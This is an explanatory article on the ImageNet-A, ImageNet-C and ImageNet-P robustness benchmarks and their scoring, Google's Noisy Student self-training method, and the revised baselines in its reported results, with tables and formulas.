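# Noisy Student, Big Transfer and the first industry results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C

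## What are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, and how are they scored?

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C are two sets of images for testing how well image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture, handle pictures unlike the ones they learned from. ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs to which software has added noise, blur, fog and other defects. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a widely used classifier got wrong. Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, made ImageNet-C with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, and ImageNet-A with colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Washington and the University of Chicago. In November 2019, Google researchers reported scores on both sets in the abstract of a paper on Noisy Student, a way of training classifiers with unlabeled images. Google's Big Transfer models were later tested on both sets too. The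 two sets use different scales, and a lower score is better on ImageNet-C, while a higher score is better on ImageNet-A.

### ImageNet and distribution shift

The classes in both sets come from ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification. According to the ImageNet site, it has 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 for each of 1,000 classes. Researchers compare finished models on a validation set of another 50,000 photographs, 50 per class. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's first guess is the correct class. Top-1 error is the percentage for which it is wrong. ResNet-50, a medium-sized network used throughout this literature, has an error of 23.9% on the validation set, or an accuracy of 76.1%.

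A model can do well on ImageNet's validation photographs and still be unreliable elsewhere, because those photographs came out of the same collecting effort as the training photographs. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model trained on and the images it is tested on, such as fog, an odd camera angle or an animal against an unusual background. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, noted that ImageNet's own test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups. It called ImageNet classifiers "decidedly subhuman", at least when the test images no longer resemble the training images, though some people had by then called them "superhuman".

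### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation photographs, each at five severities. This gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images, each with the same label as its original. The table lists the corruptions and their everyday causes. The AlexNet column gives that 2012 network's average error over the five severities, and the last column gives ResNet-50's error as a percentage of AlexNet's.

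| Family | Corruption | Everyday cause or effect | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50 relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | low light | 88.6% | 80 |
| | Shot noise | the discrete nature of light | 89.4% | 82 |
| | Impulse noise | bit errors | 92.3% | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a lens out of focus | 82.0% | 75 |
| | Frosted glass blur | frosted windows or panels | 82.6% | 89 |
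| | Motion blur | a fast-moving camera | 78.6% | 78 |
| | Zoom blur | a camera rushing toward the object | 79.8% | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | flakes in front of the object | 86.7% | 78 |
| | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% | 75 |
| | Fog | a haze over the object | 81.9% | 66 |
| | Brightness | changing daylight | 56.5% | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting and the object's color | 85.3% | 71 |
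| | Elastic transformation | small regions stretch or shrink | 64.6% | 85 |
| | Pixelation | enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8% | 77 |
| | JPEG compression | lossy storage | 60.7% | 77 |

At the lowest severity, some corruptions are hard to notice, and at the highest, little of the object may remain visible. Where possible, the software also varies a corruption within a severity level, for example by giving each image its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images have slight JPEG artifacts. In their download notes, available in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, they strongly recommend using these files rather than recomputing the corruptions, so that everyone tests on the same pixels.

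Most robustness research at the time dealt with something else, adversarial examples: images that an attacker has changed by a tiny amount, calculated to mislead one particular classifier. Adversarial robustness is therefore a worst case. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$, it is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

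Corruption robustness is an average, taken over a set $C$ of corruptions that have nothing to do with the classifier under test:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

People see through snow, blur and pixelation without much trouble, and Hendrycks and Dietterich called this kind of robustness essential for deep learning systems in safety-critical applications. Their abstract also says that ImageNet-C shows which classifiers are preferable in such applications. That is a lot to conclude from a test that contains no safety-critical task, only the usual 1,000 classes with defects added to the images. A ranking by the average is at best a hint about which classifier to try first in a car or a hospital.

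Training on the corruptions would also defeat the purpose of the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version with the same 15 corruptions, prohibited training on any of the 75 variants. A year later they only discouraged it and asked researchers to disclose it. Researchers may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard cropping and mirroring. They can tune their models on four corruptions outside the official 15: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They may also add any other training sets, so a company with hundreds of millions of private photographs may use them.

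### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions do far more damage than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness. To put the 15 on a common footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each by AlexNet's. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

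and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better.

Suppose there are only two corruptions, and a classifier has average errors of 30% and 20% on them, while AlexNet has 80% and 40%. The ratios are 30/80, or 37.5%, and 20/40, or 50%. The mCE is the average of these ratios, 43.75%, although the classifier gets 25% of the images wrong.

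An mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, so it is not an error rate, although it is written with a percent sign. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, while its average error on ImageNet-C is about 78.9%. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to an error of about 61%. Scores can exceed 100, as with SqueezeNet, a small network whose mCE is 104.4, and a classifier that got every image wrong would score about 129. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors, so an extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as an extra point on impulse noise.

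SqueezeNet's result has another lesson in it. On clean images it is slightly better than AlexNet, with an error of 41.8% against 43.5%, and yet it does worse on the corrupted ones, mostly because JPEG compression throws it badly (134 on that corruption). Clean accuracy and corruption robustness can come apart, and the mCE mixes them, since a model that makes fewer mistakes on clean images starts with an advantage on spoiled ones. For this reason there is a second measure, the relative mCE, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

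$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

Here $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error on the original photographs, and the relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

Progress since 2012 looks much smaller when measured by relative mCE. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on corrupted ones, an increase of about 35 points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 61%, an increase of about 37 points. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer errors on images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" between the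 two models.

This pattern did not hold for every network Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4). ResNeXt-50 has a clean error only one point below ResNet-50's, but an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. The much larger ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that still larger networks might do better, and the companies went on to try them.

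Small differences in mCE between papers may not be meaningful, though. According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, another group's plain ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6, almost four points worse than the standard figure for the same architecture.

### ImageNet-P and the mean flip rate

The 2019 paper came with a companion set, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model keeps its mind made up. From each validation photograph the software generates a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which very little happens: the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, say, or grows slightly brighter. There are ten kinds of sequence (Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale). The score depends on how often the model's first guess changes along the way. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames made with perturbation $p$, the flip probability is

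$$FP^f_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big(f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big) \neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\Big),$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a changed guess and 0 for an unchanged one. The noise sequences are an exception. Their frames do not build on one another, so the comparison is always with the clean first frame. Division by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate, or mFR. As with the mCE, AlexNet stands at 100 and lower is better.

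The mFR formula doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that gave every photograph the same label would have a perfect score of zero. For that reason, mFR is only meaningful alongside accuracy. The first results were poor. When a picture changed slightly in scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time. Models also rank differently on ImageNet-P than on ImageNet-C. VGG-19, an older design, has a better mFR than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a worse mCE.

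### How ImageNet-A came about

Each picture in ImageNet-C is a validation photograph with a known defect added. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues instead searched for photographs that classifiers get wrong and left them unaltered. They called these "natural adversarial examples" and argued that an attacker doesn't need to compute a distortion if they can use a photograph the classifier is known to get wrong. They wanted to measure worst-case performance on real pictures.

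"Natural Adversarial Examples" built ImageNet-A from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that a mistake among them would be egregious, like taking a Persian cat for a candle rather than a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. It left out rare classes such as snow leopard, classes that had changed since 2012 such as iPod, and classes that overlap, such as bee and honeycomb. It then collected photographs for each class from iNaturalist, where users identify animals, from Flickr, and from the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on labels and tags that users had supplied.

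The team first filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 classifiers. One was fine-tuned on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet model restricted to those classes. Each classified ten crops of every photograph. The team discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or if either network's confidence in the correct class was above 15%.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were heavily over-represented at this stage, so the team limited each one to 15 images on the shortlist. Finally, they went through the shortlist by hand and kept the images that were of good quality, showed a single class and matched their label. Graduate students did the labeling over several months.

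For example, the team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs, of which 8,925 passed a basic filter and 1,452 reached the shortlist. They kept 80, about one in a thousand, though they could have kept hundreds more. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, an average of between 37 and 38 per class. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because some classes would have had none left after the first round.

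The ImageNet-A score is top-1 accuracy, and higher is better. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the 7,500 images with labels from the full 1,000 classes, although only 200 of them appear. A model that guesses at random among those 200 would get 0.5%.

### The first scores

The table compares several older networks. The first four columns of figures come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and the last comes from Hendrycks and colleagues.

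| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.77% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 | 2.11% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 | 1.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 | 2.17% |

Ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on ImageNet's regular photographs of the same 200 classes, but they get almost everything wrong on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 was bound to fail, because the filter should have removed every image that a ResNet-50 could classify. Its 2.17% presumably comes from a separately trained copy or a different test setting. It is more telling that networks with no part in the selection also failed. These include AlexNet, a far older design, and DenseNet-121, a quite different one, which scored only 2.16%.

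The team drew some conclusions about what goes wrong by looking at many failures among tens of thousands of candidate pictures. Classifiers rely on color and texture, so a black and white dragonfly is labeled a skunk. They also rely on the surroundings, so a hummingbird feeder can lead them to predict a hummingbird. One network labeled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin. Across a series of frames of one swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The paper does not measure how much each of these problems contributes to the low scores.

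Methods popular at the time for making models more robust hardly helped. The team trained a ResNeXt-50 from scratch on the 200 classes and got 1.31% on ImageNet-A. Training against a strong simulated attacker raised that to 2.69% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.22% to 81.88%. Training with Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings, gave 2.09% and lowered ordinary accuracy far more. Larger models and changes in design helped more. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scored 6.05%, or 9.35% with an added module that reweights the network's internal features. The largest ResNeXt the team tested reached 10.2%, and Res2Net-152, which processes an image at several scales within each layer, reached 22.4%.

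*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) changed between its first circulation and its publication at the computer vision conference CVPR. The earlier text presents the pictures as adversarial examples that occur in nature. The published abstract emphasizes filtering as a way to get test sets with few "spurious cues", meaning backgrounds and other incidental details that give the class away. The method for building ImageNet-A stayed the same, but some scores changed. ResNeXt-50 scores 1.3% in the earlier text and 4.81% in the later table, probably because the first figure belongs to the copy trained on only 200 classes. The later table also includes networks that did not exist when the Google researchers first reported their results, such as DeiT-base at 28.2%.

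## How does Noisy Student training work?

Noisy Student training uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from ImageNet's labeled photographs and then predicts labels for a large collection of unlabeled ones. The student learns from both collections while the training software distorts its images and switches off parts of the network at random. The student then becomes the teacher, and the cycle repeats. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) ran three such cycles at Google and reached 88.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

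### Self-training and distillation

The method combines two older ideas. In self-training, which goes back to the 1960s, researchers train a model (the teacher) on labeled data, use it to label more data, and then train a model (the student) on all of it. A label that comes from a model is called a pseudo label. A hard pseudo label is a single class, such as "canoe", while a soft one is a set of probabilities, such as 80% canoe and 20% submarine. The danger is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes as if they were true.

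The other idea is distillation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large, slow network into a small one that would be practical to run for many users. They trained the small network on the large one's soft labels, the probabilities it assigns to every class, which contain more information than a single class does. For example, the large network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. These ratios reflect how the large network generalizes.

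In a test on handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the ordinary labels, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against the missing digit, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave that digit on images of other digits.

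Distillation normally uses a student smaller than the teacher and little or no noise. Xie and colleagues wanted the student to outperform the teacher, so they made it at least as large and used noise to make its training harder. They called this "knowledge expansion". They also wrote that distillation does not consider unlabeled data, which is too strong, because Hinton and colleagues had said that the transfer set could consist entirely of unlabeled images.

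### The four steps

The training data consist of $n$ labeled images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $m$ unlabeled images $\tilde{x}_i$. A network with weights $\theta$ gives class probabilities $f(x, \theta)$ for image $x$, and $f^{\text{noised}}$ is the same network with noise switched on. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives low probability to classes to which the label assigns high probability.

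1. Train a teacher on the labeled images, with weights $\theta^t$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f^{\text{noised}}(x_i, \theta^t)\big).$$

2. Switch the noise off and let the trained teacher, with weights $\theta^t_*$, label the undistorted unlabeled images:

$$\tilde{y}_i = f(\tilde{x}_i, \theta^t_*).$$

3. Train a student of equal or larger size on both sets, with noise, so that its weights $\theta^s$ minimize

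$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f^{\text{noised}}(x_i, \theta^s)\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(\tilde{y}_i, f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde{x}_i, \theta^s)\big).$$

4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

Xie and colleagues put labeled and unlabeled images into one batch and averaged the loss over all of them, so the two sets did not get the equal weight that the formula in step 3 gives them. Their first two cycles used 14 unlabeled images for every labeled one, which gave pseudo-labeled images about 93% of the weight.

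In many competing methods at the time, the network labeled images for itself as it trained, with no separate teacher, and its labels were poor early in training. Xie and colleagues tried such methods in preliminary experiments and found that they worked less well on ImageNet, which has enough labeled images to train a good teacher first.

### Why a perfect copy stops learning

Take an unlabeled photograph that the teacher labels 0.8 canoe and 0.2 submarine, and suppose the student currently gives 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is

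$$-(0.8 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.59.$$

It is lowest when the student gives exactly the teacher's probabilities:

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50.$$

Training follows the gradient, which is how the loss changes as the network's raw score for each class changes. Hinton and colleagues give a formula for it, which in the ordinary setting is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Here that is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ for canoe and $0.4 - 0.2 = +0.2$ for submarine, so the next update raises the canoe score and lowers the submarine score. Once the student matches the teacher, both differences are zero and the photograph no longer changes the student.

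Xie and colleagues write that the loss would then be zero. In this example it would actually be 0.50, because the teacher's label is itself uncertain, but the gradient would be zero. They are still right that, without something extra, training would not push the student past its teacher. Hard labels would still produce a gradient, since the student's 0.8 is below the target of 1, but they would only raise the student's confidence in the teacher's top prediction, whether or not it is correct.

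With noise, even a student that is an exact copy of the teacher gets a gradient. If the photograph is rotated, its colors are faded and a few of the network's layers are skipped, the student's prediction may shift to 0.6 and 0.4. The label is still 0.8 and 0.2, because the teacher saw the clean photograph and used all its layers. The gradient from this mismatch trains the student to recognize the canoe in a distorted photograph as well as the teacher does in a clean one.

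### The noise

The distortions come from RandAugment, which Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues at Google had published shortly before (*RandAugment*, 2019). It has a list of 14 operations, including rotating, shearing and shifting the image, changing its color, contrast, brightness or sharpness, and reducing its number of tones. For each training image, it picks $N$ operations at random with equal probability and applies them all at the same strength $M$. Earlier methods searched among roughly $10^{32}$ possible recipes, which took a lot of computation and was usually done with a small stand-in network. RandAugment has only $N$ and $M$ to set, and trying a handful of values is enough.

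Noisy Student uses RandAugment with $N = 2$ and $M = 27$. The strength scale originally ended at 10, so 27 is severe, but Cubuk and colleagues had found that larger networks benefit from stronger distortion. Their best $M$ was 9 for ResNet-50 and 17 for the mid-sized EfficientNet-B5. EfficientNets, the Google networks that Noisy Student uses, range from B0, with 5.3 million parameters, to B7, with 66 million. On B7, RandAugment raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.0% to 85.0%. Xie and colleagues also used RandAugment for the EfficientNets they trained on labels alone, so adding it does not explain Noisy Student's gains over those networks. A few of its operations, such as brightness and contrast, resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C.

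The rest of the noise is inside the network. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal signals to zero during training, and Noisy Student applies it to the final layer at a rate of one half. Stochastic depth, which comes from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, skips whole layers, or blocks of layers, and passes their input straight on. Early layers extract basic features that everything later depends on, so they survive more often. In a network of $L$ blocks, block $\ell$ stays active with probability

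$$p_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}(1 - p_L).$$

Noisy Student sets $p_L$, the probability that the last block is active, to 0.8. A block halfway through the network is then active 90% of the time, and on average about a tenth of the blocks are inactive.

A network with $L$ blocks that can each be on or off has $2^L$ possible shortened versions, and Huang and colleagues interpreted the full network as a kind of average of them all. If so, the teacher, which labels images with every block on, averages many networks, and the student has to match it while running as just one shortened network. This plausibly explains why stochastic depth helps here, though it had not always helped before. Huang and colleagues cut errors on small images with it, but on ImageNet their network did slightly worse with it (21.98% error) than without it (21.78%).

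### The full recipe

The unlabeled images came from JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. These images have machine-made labels, but Xie and colleagues ignored them. They removed pictures that are also in ImageNet's validation set, then ran a small EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet, over the rest and kept only the images it classified with confidence above 0.3. Images with low confidence usually show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

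They then kept at most 130,000 images per class, choosing those with the highest confidence, and duplicated images at random in classes that had fewer. This gave 130 million images, of which 81 million were unique, so the student trained on little more than a quarter of the 300 million unlabeled images mentioned in the abstract. Balancing the classes helped only small networks, raising accuracy by 0.3 points for B0 and not at all for B3.

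Noisy Student's main result uses EfficientNet-L2, a wider and deeper version of B7 with 480 million parameters. Trained only on labeled images, it reached 85.5%, just half a point above B7. The table shows what the three cycles added.

| Cycle | Teacher | Student | Unlabeled images per labeled image in a batch | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B7, trained on labels (85.0%) | L2 | 14 | 87.6% |
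| 2 | L2 from cycle 1 | L2 | 14 | 88.1% |
| 3 | L2 from cycle 2 | L2 | 28 | 88.4% |

Each student trained from scratch for 350 passes over the labeled images. The unlabeled set is about a hundred times larger, so each student made fewer passes over it, roughly 49 in each of the first two cycles and 98 in the third. Training ended with a short fine-tuning on undistorted labeled images at a higher resolution.

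Most of the improvement came in the first cycle. The last 0.3 points may be due more to the larger share of unlabeled images than to the better teacher. In a separate experiment with an L2 teacher that had 87.4% accuracy, an L2 student also reached 87.4% when its batches had three unlabeled images for each labeled one, and 87.9% when they had six.

One cycle of training L2 at the 14-to-1 ratio took six days on a Cloud TPU v3 Pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips with 2,048 cores, or close to 300,000 core-hours. The final model needed two of these runs and a third with twice as many unlabeled images per batch, so the full recipe required more computing power than most university groups had access to.

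### What each part contributes

To test whether the noise matters, Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B5 students with B5 teachers and removed the noise from the unlabeled images. They kept it on the labeled images so that a drop in accuracy could not come from the student memorizing them.

| Training of EfficientNet-B5 | 1.3 million unlabeled images | 130 million unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
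| Labeled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without image distortion | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without distortion, stochastic depth or dropout | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Teacher also noised while labeling | 83.7% | 84.4% |

(The columns also differ in the strength of the distortion: the smaller experiment used only standard shifts and flips, and the larger one used RandAugment.)

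With 130 million images, the method gained 1.1 points of accuracy, but removing the student's noise reduced that gain by 0.8 points. Removing it with 1.3 million images eliminated the whole gain. Adding noise to the teacher in the larger experiment lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, almost as much as removing the student's noise, so clean labels matter too. The experiment did not test stochastic depth and dropout separately.

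These differences are small. On 50,000 validation images, an accuracy near 85% has a sampling error of about 0.16 points, although comparisons on the same images are somewhat more precise. The conference version of *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* gives 84.9% where the later text gives 85.1%. The order of the rows is the same in both versions, and accuracy falls step by step in both columns as noise is removed, so the main finding looks sound.

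It is less clear why the student without noise still beat its teacher by 0.3 points in the larger experiment. Xie and colleagues suggested that the random batches of images used in ordinary training act as a little noise. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) offer another possibility in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*. They studied linear regression with more parameters than examples, which is simple enough to analyze exactly. In that setting, a student that fits its teacher's predictions on new inputs loses part of the teacher's random error but keeps most of the strong patterns, even without added noise.

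In Wu and colleagues' regression model, each round removes some error and some real signal, so repetition first lowers the total error and then raises it. Noisy Student's accuracy was still rising when it stopped after three cycles. It also has a further protection because it trains on ImageNet's human labels in every cycle, whereas the regression model uses the true data only at the start.

Student size is the other part of the method that Xie and colleagues stressed. With the same teacher, a larger student always did better. But larger networks also do better without Noisy Student training. The table below combines results from several of their experiments to show how much of the improvement comes from size alone.

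| Teacher | Student of the same size | Student one size up | The larger network, trained on labels alone | The larger network, taught by its own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (77.3%) | 77.9% | B1: 79.5% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| B2 (80.0%) | 80.7% | B3: 82.0% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| B4 (83.2%) | 84.0% | B5: 84.7% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

A B1 student taught by a B0 scores 2.2 points higher than its teacher, but only 0.3 points higher than a B1 trained without a teacher, and lower than a B1 taught by another B1. A bigger student therefore helps mainly because it is a bigger network, though a weaker teacher can still improve a stronger student slightly.

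Smaller networks improve more with a better teacher. When the finished L2 model, at 88.4% accuracy, taught them, each scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than it had with a teacher of its own size. B4 rose from 84.4% to 85.3%, with fewer parameters than ResNet-50. This is close to ordinary distillation, in which a large teacher trains a small student, and it is probably the most practical use of the method when the final model has to run on limited compute.

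Several smaller findings concern the unlabeled images and the way the student trains:

- B4 needed only a sixteenth of the unlabeled images, about 8 million, to get 83.9%, against 84.0% with all of them. Larger networks may have more use for the rest.
- Soft and hard labels both worked for images on which the teacher was confident. For the others, which mostly lie outside ImageNet's classes, hard labels could make the student worse, while soft labels did no harm.
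- Training on both sets at once beat training on pseudo labels first and fine-tuning on real ones afterwards. For B0 the figures were 77.9% and 77.5%.
- Starting the student from its teacher's weights saved time but could trap it. A B7 student that began as a copy of an 86.4% teacher was stuck at 86.4%, while one that started from scratch reached 86.9%.

The method also worked on an older design, raising ResNet-50 from 77.6% to 78.9%, so it does not depend on EfficientNet.

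### The same method with public images

Nobody outside Google could check results that depend on JFT-300M, so Xie and colleagues repeated part of the work with YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr material, using the same filter and settings. Only 34 million distinct images passed the filter, because most classes had too few images, and duplication again brought the total to 130 million. The researchers used a teacher and student of the same size and ran only one cycle.

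| Network | Labels alone | With YFCC100M | With JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.2% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.0% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 85.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |

(The table leaves out B0. Its published YFCC100M figures are identical to B1's and are probably a misprint.)

Public photographs gave most of the gain. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, only 0.1 to 0.3 points, to the smaller number of images. That is possible, although their B4 experiment had shown hardly any benefit beyond 8 million images. The public-photograph experiment supports the method, but it stops at B7 and measures ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so it does not show whether an L2 trained with public images would have had the same scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

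### What became of the method

Training a student on distorted images, using labels generated from clean or lightly altered versions, is now routine. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to segmentation, the task of outlining objects in an image, when few labels are available. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey, describes the same pattern in models that link images and text. *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), a lip-reading paper, lists Noisy Student as a representative pseudo-label method. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) applies pseudo labels to a language model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

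Much of the newer work tries to deal with bad pseudo labels, which Noisy Student handled with a simple confidence filter. Telesco and Orlando (2026), in *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation*, used Noisy Student as their baseline for outlining parts of the optic nerve in eye photographs, a step in screening for glaucoma. A separate network estimated the quality of each pseudo label, and better labels counted for up to twice as much in training. Overlap with doctors' outlines of the optic cup rose from 85.1% to 86.1% on one familiar dataset, but results on unfamiliar datasets were mixed. Discarding the poor labels worked no better overall than the baseline, apparently because it also made the training data less varied.

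A bigger change since 2019 is that researchers now usually start from a foundation model, a network already trained on millions or billions of images, instead of an untrained network. This leaves less for unlabeled images to add. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, using six datasets with few labels per class. They adjusted a small part of DINOv2, a foundation model for images, with a common technique called LoRA. Using the labeled images alone, it averaged 56.0%. Plain self-training lowered that to 52.9%. When they instead pooled the pseudo labels of four models, built by adjusting two foundation models in two ways each, the student reached 61.2%, with no confidence filter and only one cycle.

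## What did Noisy Student report, and why did its baseline change?

Xie and colleagues reported two different gains on ImageNet-A. In the first version of their paper, from 11 November 2019, Noisy Student raised the best accuracy from 16.6% to 74.2%. In later versions, the increase was from 61.0% to 83.7%. The higher final score is from a better-trained model, but both baselines are from the same older model, Facebook's largest ResNeXt WSL. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, reported its accuracy as 16.6% in July 2019 and 61.0% in December. The revised Noisy Student paper cut the reported gain from 57.6 points to 22.7 and reversed one of the first version's conclusions, though Noisy Student kept a large lead on all three robustness test sets.

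### The two abstracts

| Measure | Previous best, first version | Noisy Student, first version | Previous best, later versions | Noisy Student, later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A accuracy (higher is better) | 16.6% | 74.2% | 61.0% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | 45.7 | 31.2 | 45.7 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P mFR (lower is better) | 27.8 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 12.2 |

The previous best scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P stayed the same, but the gains grew from 14.5 to 17.4 points of mCE on ImageNet-C and from 11.7 to 15.6 points of mFR on ImageNet-P. By then Xie and colleagues had a better model, with an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 88.4%, up from 87.4% for the best model in the first version.

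The better model probably also explains why Noisy Student's own ImageNet-A score rose by 9.5 points, while its ImageNet score rose by one. Both versions give 49.6% on ImageNet-A for an EfficientNet-L2 trained only on labeled images, which suggests that Google did not change how it scored the set.

The previous best scores in the later paper's summary table come from two models, although the table lists them in a single row. The ImageNet record of 86.4% belonged to FixRes ResNeXt-101 WSL, a version of Facebook's model adjusted for larger images. The three robustness scores belong to the original model, which scored 85.4% on ImageNet.

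### Orhan's tests of Facebook's models

Facebook had trained the ResNeXt WSL (weakly supervised learning) models on Instagram photographs, with hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The supervision is weak because a hashtag is only a rough guide to what a picture shows. After Facebook released four of the models, Orhan, a researcher at New York University, tested whether so much training data had made them more robust. He compared them with an ordinary ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet. It has the same design as the smallest Instagram model, so a difference between those two must come from the training data.

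These are his December scores. The width is a measure of model size, and the widest model has 829 million parameters.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, width 8, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 10.2% | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1 |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 8 | 82.2% | 45.4% | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8 |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 16 | 84.2% | 53.1% | 48.8 | 65.0 | 32.7 |
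| ResNeXt WSL, width 32 | 85.1% | 58.1% | 47.0 | 63.8 | 29.7 |
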